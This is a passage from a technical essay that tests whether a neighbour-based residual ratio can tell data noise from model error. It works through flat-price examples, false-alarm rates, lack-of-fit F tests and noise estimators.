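and the ratio is 5.71/40.00 ≈ 0.14 instead of 0.1. In the erratic market, both parts remain at 40.00 and the ratio is still 1.0. The adjustment always moves the ratio towards 1, and never past it.

The change matters most for small errors. Suppose the model is usually within 0.2 of the price and misses one flat by 1. The 2023 formula gives a ratio of 0.2, which looks suspicious, even though an error of 1 hardly deserves investigation if prices within about 3 of each other are interchangeable. The adjusted ratio is 0.98. The adjustment also avoids the division by zero that the 2023 formula requires when a prediction is exactly right. The adjusted denominator never falls below one and a half deviations, or 4.5 here, so a perfect prediction in the steady market gets a ratio of 5.71/4.5 = 1.27.

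### Replacing the neighbours' errors with their spread

The other change is a shortcut for the local residual. Computing a leave-one-out residual for every neighbour takes a separate prediction each time, which is slow for large datasets. Hazard and colleagues instead compute the weighted average distance of the neighbours' outcomes from the prediction for the case in question, so the neighbours need no predictions of their own. The four neighbouring flats in the previous section sold for 290, 320, 286 and 304, and their weighted average distance from the prediction of 300 is about 13.

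They report that the shortcut matches the actual error more closely than the average of the leave-one-out residuals, for several ways of choosing the nearby cases, including the nearest 30. That is a good reason to use it for forecasting the size of an error. But it measures something different from how well a model does on the neighbours. Here is the steady market again, now with prices:

| Neighbour | Sale price | Model's prediction | Residual | Distance of price from 300 |
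|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 246 | +4 | 50 |
| 2 | 270 | 275 | −5 | 30 |
| 3 | 300 | 297 | +3 | 0 |
| 4 | 330 | 336 | −6 | 30 |
| 5 | 350 | 348 | +2 | 50 |
| Mean absolute value | | | 4 | 32 |

The prices differ widely, perhaps because the flats differ in size, and the model accounts for nearly all of the difference. With the leave-one-out residuals, the adjusted ratio is 0.14, which suggests that the model is at fault. With the shortcut (and equal weights), the ratio is 32/40 = 0.8, and the same error looks like ordinary noise.

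The two quantities should be closer in the Howso method, where the prediction is an average of the neighbours' outcomes. They can differ widely when someone uses neighbours to examine another kind of model, such as a regression that has learned how price rises with area. Anyone who applies the blame rule to such a model should use its actual errors on the neighbours.

### Looking for anomalous values

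In the 2025 paper, Hazard and colleagues also give residual conviction a different purpose, which is to find the anomalous value in a record. They do not repeat the claim about data and model. Their example is a grape that might be unusually large, sour or oddly shaped. These properties have different units, and a size that is extraordinary for a grape may be small for an apple. A ratio of errors has no units and accounts for context, so it can be used to rank the properties by how unexpected they are.

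The method can predict any feature from the others, so it can compute a ratio for each value in our flat's record. If the ratios for the area and the year are near 1 and the ratio for the price is 0.14, the price is the value to check. Someone may have typed 340 instead of 304. If so, the true error was only 4 and the model did as well as usual. The paper checks a well-known census dataset this way and finds that combinations of capital gains, education and native country stand out in the most anomalous records.

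Under the 2023 rule, with its implied second half, a low ratio therefore suggests a fault in the model, whereas in the 2025 paper it suggests something odd about the recorded value.

Hazard and colleagues call the ratio of a feature's average residual to its deviation the missing certainty ratio, and use it to estimate how much uncertainty further information could remove. In their hypothetical example, a river feeds a pond through a sluice gate. The ratio is very large when the pond's water level is predicted only from the position of the crank that moves the gate. Adding the gate's height lowers the ratio somewhat, because missing teeth in the gear make the crank an imperfect guide to that height. Adding the river's level as well brings the ratio close to 1.

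If errors of 40 and a deviation of 3 were typical of the whole flat database, the missing certainty ratio for price would be about 13, which would strongly suggest that a useful feature is missing. This is consistent with the 2023 rule's result for the erratic market, because an unrecorded view counts as data uncertainty until somebody records it. Data uncertainty can therefore sometimes be reduced by recording more features.

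### Unusual cases and unusual errors

Similarity conviction and familiarity conviction can be confused with residual conviction because they share its name and form. They measure how unusual a case is and do not involve a prediction error.

Similarity conviction compares distances. Banerjee and colleagues first compute each case's typical distance to its k nearest neighbours, using the harmonic mean, which gives the closest neighbours the most influence. They then divide the neighbours' average typical distance by the case's own. If a penthouse's nearest neighbours are studios that are typically 0.5 from their own neighbours, and the penthouse is typically 5 from the studios, its similarity conviction is 0.1, though the model may still price it perfectly. Our flat in the steady market might have dozens of close matches and a similarity conviction of 1, but still have a residual conviction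 of 0.1.

Familiarity conviction is calculated from the whole dataset. Each case has a share of the sum of these typical distances. To score a case, the method replaces its share with the average share and measures how much the full set of shares changes. Its familiarity conviction is the average change over all cases divided by the change for that case. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of points in a regular grid. A new point right beside an existing one is easy to predict, but it has a low familiarity conviction because it breaks the even spacing. The measure can therefore pick out suspicious near-copies as well as remote outliers.

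Both papers test measures of this kind as anomaly detectors, with mixed results. In 2023, Banerjee and colleagues flagged every case with a conviction below 0.7 in 20 datasets with labelled anomalies. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the anomalies and raises few false alarms. Similarity conviction averaged 0.49, the best of six rival methods 0.45, and familiarity conviction 0.32. They report the highest score on 12 of the 20 datasets, but that count uses the better of their two measures for each dataset and includes two ties. On its own, similarity conviction scored highest outright on nine.

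The 2025 test was less favourable. Hazard and colleagues inserted four kinds of artificial anomaly into 41 datasets and measured how often each method ranked a random anomaly above a random normal case, where guessing would score 0.5. Similarity conviction scored 0.77, well below the 0.88 of a plain nearest-neighbour detector. The closely related surprisal contribution conviction also scored 0.88. The paper gives the same formula for both convictions, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Howso's full detector, which combines several measures with clustering, scored highest, at 0.90. Residual conviction is an optional part of that detector, and the comparison gives no score for it alone.

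### Whether anyone has tested the rule

Neither paper tests the claim that a ratio near 1 indicates uncertainty in the data. Banerjee and colleagues run experiments on classification, regression and anomaly detection, and their appendices contain a derivation, descriptions of the datasets and methods, and scores for individual datasets. Hazard and colleagues report on many more tasks, including causal discovery and synthetic data. Good predictions show that the method finds relevant neighbours, but not that the size of an error relative to the neighbours' errors reveals its cause.

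A direct test would need simulated data, where the true mean for every case is known. One could then split each error into noise and model error, and check whether errors with ratios near 1 are mostly noise and those with low ratios are mostly model error.

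## Does a normal-sized error mean the data are to blame?

Written out as an argument, the neighbour rule has four steps:

1. The k nearest neighbours are comparable to the case in question.
2. The model's residuals on those neighbours measure the noise in that part of the data.
3. An error of about the same size is therefore noise.
4. A much larger error is therefore the model's fault.

The fourth step would not follow even if the other three were correct, because an unusually large error can also be noise. The more basic problem is in the second step, because a residual contains the model's own error as well as noise, and averaging over several neighbours does not remove an error they all share.

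### When the model misses every neighbour in the same direction

Take the erratic market again, where the model was off by about 40 on each neighbour, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Now keep the sizes of those errors and give them all a plus sign:

| Market | Neighbours' residuals | Average with signs | Local residual | Ratio for our flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | +35, −42, +38, −45, +40 | +5.2 | 40 | 1.0 |
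| Underpriced | +35, +42, +38, +45, +40 | +40 | 40 | 1.0 |

The rule attributes our flat's error of +40 to the data in both markets. But in the underpriced market the model is about 40 too low for every flat of this kind. This is local bias, a model error in the same direction across a neighbourhood. Adding 40 to the predictions would shrink the neighbours' residuals to −5, +2, −2, +5 and 0, and remove the error on our flat. In the erratic market, even the best single correction, adding 35, still leaves a local residual of 33.

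A typical error of 40 could come from a perfect model and noise with a standard deviation of 40, or from no noise and a gap of 40 between the prediction and the true mean. It could also come from noise of 24 and a gap of 32, since 24² + 32² = 40². Treating the local residual as noise means assuming that the model has no such gap nearby, but anyone applying the rule is trying to find out whether there is one.

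Local bias is common at the edges of the data. If price rises with area, the neighbours of the largest flats in a district are nearly all smaller, so a neighbour average underestimates the largest flats' prices. It also underestimates the prices of the next-largest flats, so the largest ones will have a ratio near 1.

More elaborate methods also mistake bias for noise. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) tested a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task. Each network predicted both an outcome and a noise level. The data came from a known formula with one feature x between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of x². Below x = 0.4 the noise is slight (0.04 at x = 0.2), but the true curve swings up and down more than seven times. The networks did not fit the curve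 there and attributed the resulting errors to noise in the data. Disagreement between the networks, a common measure of model uncertainty, stayed low in this region, presumably because they all made much the same mistake.

Jiménez and colleagues attribute the failure to regularisation, the penalties on complexity that keep a network from overfitting a limited sample. These penalties can bias a network even when it is flexible enough to represent the true curve.

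Checking the signs of the residuals would immediately reveal the underpriced market, and there are formal tests for this. It would help less with a curve that swings several times within one neighbourhood, because the model would then predict too high for some neighbours and too low for others, as it would with noise.

### How often pure noise looks like a model error

Even if the model is perfect and every residual is noise, the ratio will sometimes be low enough to cast suspicion on the model. If absolute residuals follow an exponential distribution, as Banerjee and colleagues assume, the chance of a ratio of t or lower in this case is (1 + 1/(kt))^(−k).

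To derive it, write E for our flat's absolute residual and A₁, …, A_k for those of its neighbours, all independent and with the same mean m. The ratio is t or lower when

E ≥ (A₁ + … + A_k)/(kt).

An exponential quantity with mean m exceeds any value a with probability e^(−a/m). For given neighbours, the chance of a low ratio is therefore

e^(−(A₁ + … + A_k)/(ktm)) = e^(−A₁/(ktm)) × … × e^(−A_k/(ktm)).

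The neighbours' residuals are random as well, so we average over them. Because they are independent, we can average each factor separately:

∫₀^∞ (1/m) e^(−a/m) e^(−a/(ktm)) da = 1/(1 + 1/(kt)).

Multiplying k of these together gives the formula. The mean m cancels, so the false-alarm rate is the same in a steady market as in an erratic one. As k grows, the rate approaches e^(−1/t).

Normal noise produces fewer extreme errors than exponential absolute residuals do. With many neighbours, a ratio below 0.5 then requires an error of more than 1.6 standard deviations. The table compares the two for a cut-off of 0.5:

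| Noise | 5 neighbours | 20 neighbours | Mean error known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential absolute residuals | 19% | 15% | 13.5% |
| Normal | 16% | 12% | 11% |

The assumption about the noise matters more at lower cut-offs. With five neighbours, a ratio of 0.1 or lower occurs by chance in 0.4% of cases under the exponential assumption and in about 0.05% under the normal one.

The share of flagged cases that are real faults also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 valuations, using 20 neighbours for each, and the model is badly wrong on 20 of them. With a cut-off of 0.5 and exponential residuals, noise alone would flag about 146 of the other 980. Even if the firm caught all 20 bad valuations, only about one flag in eight would be correct.

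A stricter cut-off lets larger errors go unnoticed. Holding false alarms to 1% with 20 neighbours requires a cut-off of about 0.19, so an error must be more than five times the usual size to be flagged. In the erratic market, that means an error above 200. The model could price a single flat 100 too low, and the test would usually miss it. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in anomaly detection, where the right threshold depends on how many anomalies the data contain, which nobody knows beforehand.

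### Rare sales and typing errors

Real noise can also take a form that neither distribution describes. Suppose that one flat in 50 is sold to the owner of the flat next door, who pays 40 extra to join the two flats. Nothing in the record predicts this, so it is data uncertainty for a model that has only the record. Yet in the steady market, where errors average 4, such a sale usually has a ratio of 0.1.

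A neighbourhood of five is too small to show that sales like this happen. The chance that none of the five sales was to the owner next door is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If one had been, the local residual would be about 11 and the ratio 0.28.

A typing error in the case's own price, such as 340 for 304, can produce the same low ratio. A typing error in a neighbour's price raises the ratio instead. In the steady market, the fourth neighbour sold for 330 and the model predicted 336. If a clerk had entered the price as 530, its residual would be +194. The local residual would rise from 4 to 41.6, and the ratio for our flat from 0.1 to 1.04, provided the bad record did not also change the other predictions. One wrong digit would then make the model appear not to be at fault. Using the median of the neighbours' absolute residuals instead of the mean guards against this, since the median is 4 either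 way.

Typing errors don't belong clearly to either kind of uncertainty. *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining why a model's error margins are wide, groups annotation errors with ambiguous labels and encoding choices, and marks the group as both reducible and irreducible. More sales data of the same quality would not make typing errors rarer, but checking the original contracts would correct them.

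### When the neighbours are not comparable

So far, the neighbours have at least been flats like ours. But a search for five neighbours always returns five, whether or not they are comparable. Suppose that a rent-control law applies to buildings completed before 1991 and keeps their prices within a narrow band, while newer flats sell for whatever buyers will pay. Our flat dates from 1990, and its neighbours match it in everything but the year:

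| Neighbour | Year | Residual | Local residual up to this neighbour | Ratio for our flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1990 | +4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1989 | −6 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1992 | +45 | 18 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1993 | −38 | 23 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1994 | +42 | 27 | 0.68 |

The fifth neighbour is only four years newer than our flat, but it belongs to a different market. The error of 40 looks highly suspicious with two neighbours but ordinary with five. The surprisal distance would not reflect this difference in market, because with a deviation of 5 years, a gap of four years adds only 0.15 nats and the fifth neighbour would still have a weight of 0.86. A distance learned from the outcomes might separate the two groups if the data contained enough sales on both sides of the cut-off year.

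The time of sale also matters. If prices have risen 13% since the neighbours were sold, a flat correctly valued at 300 then would now sell for 339. Its ratio in the steady market would be low because the model is out of date, even though nothing distinguishes the flat from its neighbours.

Where data are sparse, the nearest neighbours may all be too far away. If 1,000 sales were spread evenly over two features, a square containing five of them on average would cover 7% of each feature's range. With five features, the equivalent region would cover 35% of each range, or 70 m² if floor areas ran from 20 to 220 m². The model's predictions for the neighbours would also rely on remote flats, so their residuals would be large too. The ratio would then be near 1, and the rule would classify the error as data uncertainty even though more sales could reduce it. Methods based on data density test for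 this problem directly.

One can also repeat the comparison with closer and closer neighbours. In the rent-control example, cutting the neighbours from five to two lowers the local residual from 27 to 5, which suggests that the other three did not belong in the comparison. Yapicioglu and colleagues use a more careful version of this idea. They use the model's errors on all the cases in a held-out set to put an error margin around the prediction, then gradually reduce the weight of the groups least relevant to the case. They attribute the part of the margin that this removes to the pooling of unlike cases.

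However, they keep a step only if it narrows the margin, so chance alone could produce some of the narrowing. They describe the method as a diagnostic that does not estimate the true data or model uncertainty. They argue that errors pooled from many regions mix noise with model error, and that the width of the margin does not show how much each contributes in a single case.

### When someone records the view

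Even with comparable neighbours and no typing errors, recording a new feature can change the ratio. In the earlier example of the unrecorded view, flats with the same record as ours average 330 with the good view and 290 without it, with a standard deviation of 15 in each half. The model predicts 300 for all of them. Suppose our flat has the good view.

If the noise in each half is normal, the model's average absolute residual over all these flats is about 22. The ratio for our flat is 22/40, or about 0.56, which is unremarkable. Now suppose someone records which flats have the view. Among flats with the view, the average absolute residual is about 30 and the ratio rises to 0.76. Under the rule, this strengthens the case for blaming the data. But about 98% of the residuals in this group are positive, because the model is 30 too low on average. The model has a local bias for flats with the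 view, which looked like noise when all the flats were considered together.

If the firm then retrains the model with the view included, it can predict 330 for our flat. The error drops to +10 and the local residual to about 12, so the ratio is 1.2. This time the remaining error looks like noise, although another feature the model doesn't yet use might explain some of it.

The extra feature can also raise model uncertainty because it creates regions of the feature space with no training examples, as *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates.

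Hazard and colleagues, whose method led to the rule, call the distinction between data and model uncertainty "blurred" in many practical situations. They give the example of a coin flip, a textbook case of pure chance that high-speed cameras and a physics simulation could make predictable. They describe their own deviation as a combination of the two uncertainties.

### Can the two uncertainties be separated at all?

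In 2025 and 2026, several researchers questioned the distinction itself. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, conclude that no exact split is possible. They cite experiments in which estimates of data uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of model uncertainty did, and the two predicted disagreement among human annotators about equally well. If they measured different things, the estimates of model uncertainty should have done better at the first task and the estimates of data uncertainty at the second. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend starting from a practical task, such as deciding when a model should decline to answer, and using whichever estimate works.

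An experiment by Alamri and colleagues shows how a limitation of the model can be mistaken for noise in the data. They trained neural networks of different sizes to separate two classes along a curved boundary, using a problem they had constructed so that they knew the true probabilities. With 20,000 training cases, networks with only one or two hidden units (the internal elements that let a network bend its boundary) gave predictions that were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have reduced this excess, so by the usual test it was data uncertainty, but adding hidden units removed it.

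Young (2026) challenges the usual test with a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The proof uses a hidden fact that is equally likely to be true or false. In one region, which supplies all the training data, outcomes are fair coin flips whatever the hidden fact is. In a second region, the hidden fact fully determines the outcome. A prediction there has an uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The standard measure classes all of it as model uncertainty, because knowing the hidden fact would leave no uncertainty. Yet a million more cases from the first region would not reduce it, while a single case from the second would remove it completely.

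Model uncertainty therefore cannot be defined both as the quantity the standard measure gives and as the part that shrinks with more training data. Young proposes three categories instead of two: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. A property firm with sales data from only one district has the third kind about every other district, and it cannot detect this by comparing residuals within its own district.

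*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) also proposes a third category, "ontological" uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the chosen variables, categories and type of model are adequate. The firm had this kind of uncertainty about the view before anyone thought of recording it.

Defenders of the distinction accept most of these examples but draw a different conclusion. According to Alamri and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues argues that the split is always relative to a stated setup, which specifies what may change, such as the amount of data, the features or the type of model. The same uncertainty can therefore count as data uncertainty in one setup and model uncertainty in another. On this view, critiques such as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* have found faults in particular mathematical definitions, not in the distinction itself. *Uncertainty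 in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly argues that, for many practical sources of uncertainty, a richer model could explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

Young anticipates the reply that "reducible" was only meant to cover data that someone could collect in principle. Young argues that anyone who replies this way concedes the point, because reducibility then depends on which data one is allowed to collect. In practice, people who rely on the distinction usually have more of the same data in mind.

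*JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, offers another defence. It agrees that when models are too simple, the estimate of data noise will include error caused by their limitations, but argues that the inconsistency vanishes once the models are expressive enough. The large networks in Alamri and colleagues' experiment support this when data are plentiful. With only 200 training cases, the widest networks became over-confident and moved further from the truth again. Given these results and the bias from regularisation that Jiménez and colleagues found, the defence looks sound for very large datasets but much weaker for a firm with a few hundred comparable sales.

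Some evidence suggests that data uncertainty and model uncertainty can also be told apart in practice. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a model to estimate model uncertainty from prediction errors that better knowledge could reduce, and another to estimate data uncertainty from persistent ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly lowered the correlation between the estimates without harming the predictions. The estimate of data uncertainty followed the ambiguity recorded in the datasets, including disagreement among annotators, while the estimate of model uncertainty responded more to prediction error and the amount of data. But several annotators can label the same text or image, and a flat sold once offers no such repeated observations.

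I think only the relative version of the distinction holds up, but it limits what the neighbour rule can show. Even a correct verdict of "data uncertainty" would mean only that the error is noise given these features, this sample and this type of model. It would be more useful for the firm to know which change, if any, would make errors like this one smaller: data on more sales, another feature, a different model or corrected records.

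### Possible causes and how to check them

| Ratio | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Noise, given the recorded features | The neighbours' residuals have mixed signs and stay large with closer neighbours and a more flexible model |
| Near 1 | Local bias | Average the neighbours' residuals with their signs and see whether the result is far from zero |
| Near 1 | Unrecorded feature | Record the feature for the neighbours and see whether high and low residuals fall into separate groups |
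| Near 1 | Too few comparable cases | Look at how far away the k-th neighbour is, and repeat with fewer neighbours |
| Near 1 | Typing error among the neighbours | Use the median absolute residual, and inspect the neighbour with the largest error |
| Near 0 | Chance | Work out the false-alarm rate for this k, and multiply it by the number of cases checked |
| Near 0 | Typing error in the case itself | Compare the record with the original contract |
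| Near 0 | Rare but genuine outcome | Find out how the sale came about, and look for similar sales in a much larger group |
| Near 0 | Change since the neighbours were sold | Compare with the model's errors on other recent sales |
| Near 0 | Model error specific to this case | Find what sets the case apart from its neighbours, and see whether other cases that share it have errors in the same direction |

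## Separating shared model error from noise

The neighbour rule gives the same result in the erratic market and the underpriced one because it ignores the signs of the residuals. Keeping the signs distinguishes the two markets, because the average of the neighbours' residuals then estimates the local bias, and their spread around that average estimates the noise.

### Testing the average residual

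An average of five residuals will rarely be exactly zero, even if the model has no bias. Its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by the square root of their number, shows how far it typically strays by chance. These are the figures for the three markets:

| Market | Average residual | Standard deviation | Standard error | Our flat's residual minus the average |
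|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | +5.2 | 44.5 | 19.9 | +34.8 |
| Underpriced | +40.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Steady | −0.4 | 4.7 | 2.1 | +40.4 |

With five neighbours and normal noise, an average error more than 2.8 standard errors from zero would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The average is 0.3 standard errors from zero in the erratic market and more than 23 in the underpriced one. The last column compares our flat with its neighbours after allowing for their shared error. In the underpriced market, that shared error accounts for all of our flat's error. In the steady market, our flat is still more than eight standard deviations from its neighbours, so they don't share its error.

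Squaring the residuals shows what the signs add. The mean squared residual is 1,612 in both the erratic and the underpriced market, but it divides differently:

erratic: 1,612 = 5.2² + 1,585

underpriced: 1,612 = 40² + 12

The first term is the squared average, and the second is the mean squared distance from that average. This is the same split as the earlier one of expected squared error into a squared gap and a noise variance, with neighbours in place of repeated sales.

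The result for the erratic market is much weaker than it looks. A 95% confidence interval for the local bias there runs from −50 to +60, so the model could still be 40 too low for all such flats. With only five noisy neighbours, we can detect a large bias but can't rule one out. In the running example, where the noise is 25 and the model predicts 10 too low, we would need about 50 comparable sales for an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

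The test also depends on several assumptions:

- The residuals come from cases the model was not fitted to, as leave-one-out residuals do.
- The bias is about the same across the neighbourhood, including at our flat. A bias that changes sign between neighbours goes into the spread and counts as noise.
- The residuals are independent. If those of the five flats had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one developer sold them all in the same week, the true standard error would be about 2.4 times the calculated one.
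- The noise is roughly normal, or there are enough neighbours for this not to matter. Counting signs avoids the assumption, but it is a blunt test. Five residuals all have the same sign in one case in 16 even if each sign is a fair coin flip.
- Nobody chose the neighbourhood by looking at its residuals. A firm that tests ten separate neighbourhoods at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

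### Pure error and lack of fit

Statisticians developed this idea for experiments with true repeats, in which several outcomes share identical recorded features. Miller, Neill and Sherfey (1998), in *Maximin Clusters for Near-Replicate Regression Lack of Fit Tests*, trace the classical test to Ronald Fisher in 1922.

Sort the flats into groups with identical records. Write yᵢⱼ for the price of flat j in group i, ȳᵢ for the group's average price and ŷᵢ for the model's prediction, which is the same for the whole group. Each residual then has two parts:

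yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢ = (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ) + (ȳᵢ − ŷᵢ).

Square both sides and add up over all flats. The cross term for group i is 2(ȳᵢ − ŷᵢ) Σⱼ(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ), which is zero because distances from an average add up to zero. With nᵢ flats in group i, this leaves

Σ(yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢ)² = Σ(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² + Σ nᵢ(ȳᵢ − ŷᵢ)².

The first sum on the right is the pure error. No model that uses only these features could reduce it, because any such model has to give every flat in a group the same prediction. The second sum is the lack of fit, which SAS's *Testing for Lack of Fit* calls "bias" error. Penn State's *Decomposing The Error When There Are Replicates* fits a straight line that predicts the number of new bank accounts from the minimum deposit. The squared residuals add up to 14,742, of which 13,594 is lack of fit and only 1,148 is pure error, so the line is clearly the wrong shape.

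Lack of fit is not zero even for a model of the right form, because the group averages contain noise too. The test therefore turns each sum into an estimate of the noise variance. With n flats, c groups and p fitted coefficients, it uses

F = [lack of fit/(c − p)] / [pure error/(n − c)].

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the two parts as independent estimates of the random variation, only one of which depends on the model. F should be near 1 if the model is adequate, but an inadequate model inflates the numerator. The same data can be used to fit and test the model, because subtracting p accounts for the fitted coefficients.

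Suppose a firm fits a straight line to nine sales, three at each of three floor areas:

| Area (m²) | Sale prices | Average | Line's prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200, 225, 250 | 225 | 230 | −5 |
| 70 | 285, 310, 335 | 310 | 300 | +10 |
| 90 | 340, 365, 390 | 365 | 370 | −5 |

The pure error is 3,750, and dividing by 9 − 3 = 6 gives 625, a standard deviation of 25. The lack of fit is 3 × (25 + 100 + 25) = 450, and dividing by 3 − 2 = 1 leaves it at 450. F is therefore 450/625 = 0.72, far below the 5.99 needed for significance at the 5% level. If these averages are the true means, the line is 10 too low at 70 m², but nine sales with this much scatter are too few to detect the error. If the prices in each group were 5 apart instead of 25, F would be 18 and the same gaps would be significant.

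This F test assesses the model over the whole dataset. A good overall result can hide a bias in one small group, so a firm explaining the error on our flat still has to look at the gap for similar flats.

### When no two cases match exactly

Sales records contain few exact repeats. Neill and Johnson (1985), in *Testing Linear Regression Function Adequacy without Replication*, extended the test to data without any, but they derived the distribution of their statistic only for large samples. Christensen (1989), in *Lack-of-Fit Tests Based on Near or Exact Replicates*, modified an approximate test by Neill and Johnson to obtain an exact F test. Both tests rely on near replicates, which are clusters of cases with similar features.

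The numerical software library IMSL implements Christensen's test by sorting the cases into clusters, refitting the regression with an extra constant for each cluster, and testing whether these constants could all be zero. A cluster of flats that the original regression underprices would get a positive constant. The test checks every cluster for a shared error at once, while the signed-residual test checks only one neighbourhood.

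Christensen distinguishes misfit between clusters, which moves whole clusters up or down, from misfit within clusters, which is a pattern inside each one. Miller and colleagues give a trend over time among repeated measurements as an example of the second type. If a model ignores the date of sale while prices are rising, it may predict too high for the January sales in each cluster and too low for the December ones, even though the residuals average zero. Christensen derived a test for each pure type that is the most powerful of its kind, but warns that a mixture of the two "can be difficult or impossible to find".

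The test for misfit between clusters estimates the noise from what remains after fitting a constant to each cluster, so any misfit within clusters inflates the denominator of F. Suppose noise alone would give 25 in both the numerator and the denominator, and misfit between clusters adds 125 to the numerator. F is then about 150/25 = 6. If misfit within clusters also adds 125 to the denominator, F falls to 150/150 = 1, and the test no longer detects a problem even though the model is worse.

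The result also depends on how the cases are grouped. Miller and colleagues calculate that 16 cases can form 10,480,142,147 groupings. They first rule out groupings that put together cases too far apart to count as near replicates. In an example with five cases, this reduces 52 possible groupings to 15. For each remaining grouping, they find the misfit of a given size that would be hardest to detect, and they choose the grouping in which this worst case is easiest to detect. They use only the features to make this choice, because grouping the cases by how well a model fits their outcomes would make the distribution of the test statistic intractable.

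*The effect of nonnormality on near‐replicate lack‐of‐fit tests* (Bedrick and Christensen, 1999) shows that heavy-tailed noise, which produces rare, extreme outcomes, can also considerably raise the rate of false alarms when there are many clusters. Property prices probably have such tails, since a few sales are always to relatives or to the owner next door, who may pay unusual prices.

### Estimating the noise without a model

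Pairs of similar flats also provide an estimate of the noise, without any predictions. If two flats have the same true mean price, their prices differ only because of independent noise in each, so the expected squared difference is twice the noise variance. Half the mean squared difference across pairs therefore estimates the noise variance. This is the Rice estimator, which originally used neighbouring points along a single feature.

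If the true means differ by Δ, the expected value of this estimate becomes

noise variance + Δ²/2,

so it is too high whenever the neighbours are not true repeats. Suppose the noise variance is 625 and each extra square metre adds 3.5 to the true mean:

| Difference in area (m²) | Squared difference in area | Difference in true mean | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 625 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 649.5 |
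| 4 | 16 | 14 | 723 |
| 10 | 100 | 35 | 1,237.5 |

The excess grows in proportion to the squared distance. Tong, Ma and Wang (2013), in *Optimal variance estimation without estimating the mean function*, study a correction based on this pattern. The method computes the estimate at several distances, fits a straight line against the squared distance, and takes the line's value at distance zero. In the table, the line through the rows for 2 and 4 m² gives exactly 625 at distance zero, although neither row does. They prove that for large samples no other method is more precise, and that this one does as well as if the noise could be observed. The proof assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere and that the true mean varies smoothly along one evenly spaced feature.

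Noise is harder to estimate from small samples. In one of their simulations, the true mean followed a steep sine wave and there were only 30 cases. Comparing pairs at most three places apart, instead of five, cut the mean squared error of the noise estimate by three quarters, because the straight-line pattern holds only at short distances.

If we can estimate the noise variance without relying on the model, we can subtract it from the model's expected squared error to measure the model's own error. For flats like ours, subtracting a noise variance of 625 from an expected squared error of 725 leaves the squared gap of 100. The model's mistakes don't have to share a sign, so this method can also reveal a curve that the model misses in both directions. But it needs a lot of data, because with 100 flats and normal noise, even the best estimate of a variance of 625 has a standard error of about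 88, nearly as large as the difference we want to measure.

Pi and Peterson (2014), in *Estimating nonlinear regression errors without doing regression*, demonstrate the approach on the Ikeda map, a set of equations for light circulating in a laser. They generated 2,000 points without noise and tried to predict one coordinate of the next point. A linear regression on both current coordinates left an error of 89% of the outcome's standard deviation. Their estimate of the noise from close pairs was only 0.6%, so nearly all of the regression's error was misfit. When they used only one of the two coordinates, the estimate rose to 82%, because comparing pairs could not distinguish the effect of the missing coordinate from noise.

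Taking differences between residuals instead of prices removes any trend the model has captured. In the steady market, the neighbours sold for between 250 and 350, and half the mean squared difference between their prices is 1,700, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 41. For their residuals, the same calculation gives 22, or a standard deviation of 4.7. This matches the first table because half the mean squared difference over all pairs equals the sample variance.

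### Plotting the neighbours' residuals

*Local-diagnostics Plots*, a chapter in Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*, recommends looking at the whole distribution of the neighbours' residuals. A local-fidelity plot shows a histogram of these residuals beside one for the rest of the data. In the chapter's example, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicts apartment prices. Its residuals are centred near zero overall, but for the 25 nearest neighbours of one apartment they are centred near +500. The model predicts too low for apartments of this kind, and the overall residuals do not show this.

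The chapter also compares the two distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference, at any value, between the two groups' shares of residuals at or below that value. In the example, a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* gives Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class, a 25% chance of survival. For his 100 nearest neighbours, D is 0.478. If both groups had the same distribution, a difference that large would arise less than once in a billion times.

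That is strong evidence that the distributions differ, but not that the model is biased. Even a perfect model can produce different distributions. If two groups of passengers have survival chances of 25% and 5%, its residuals are −0.25 for those who died and +0.75 for those who survived in the first group, and −0.05 and +0.95 in the second. The average residual is zero in both groups, but three quarters of the residuals in the first group lie below −0.1 and none in the second do, so D is 0.75. The test responds to any difference in shape or spread, and a yes-or-no outcome produces such differences whenever the groups have different survival rates.

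Even the direction of the error is unclear in Henry's case. With 100 neighbours, the residuals may be shifted slightly upwards, which would mean that the model underestimates survival. With ten neighbours, most residuals are negative, which according to the chapter may mean that the model overestimates survival. The chapter reports that about 20 neighbours often work well, but describes the plots as mainly suitable for exploration.

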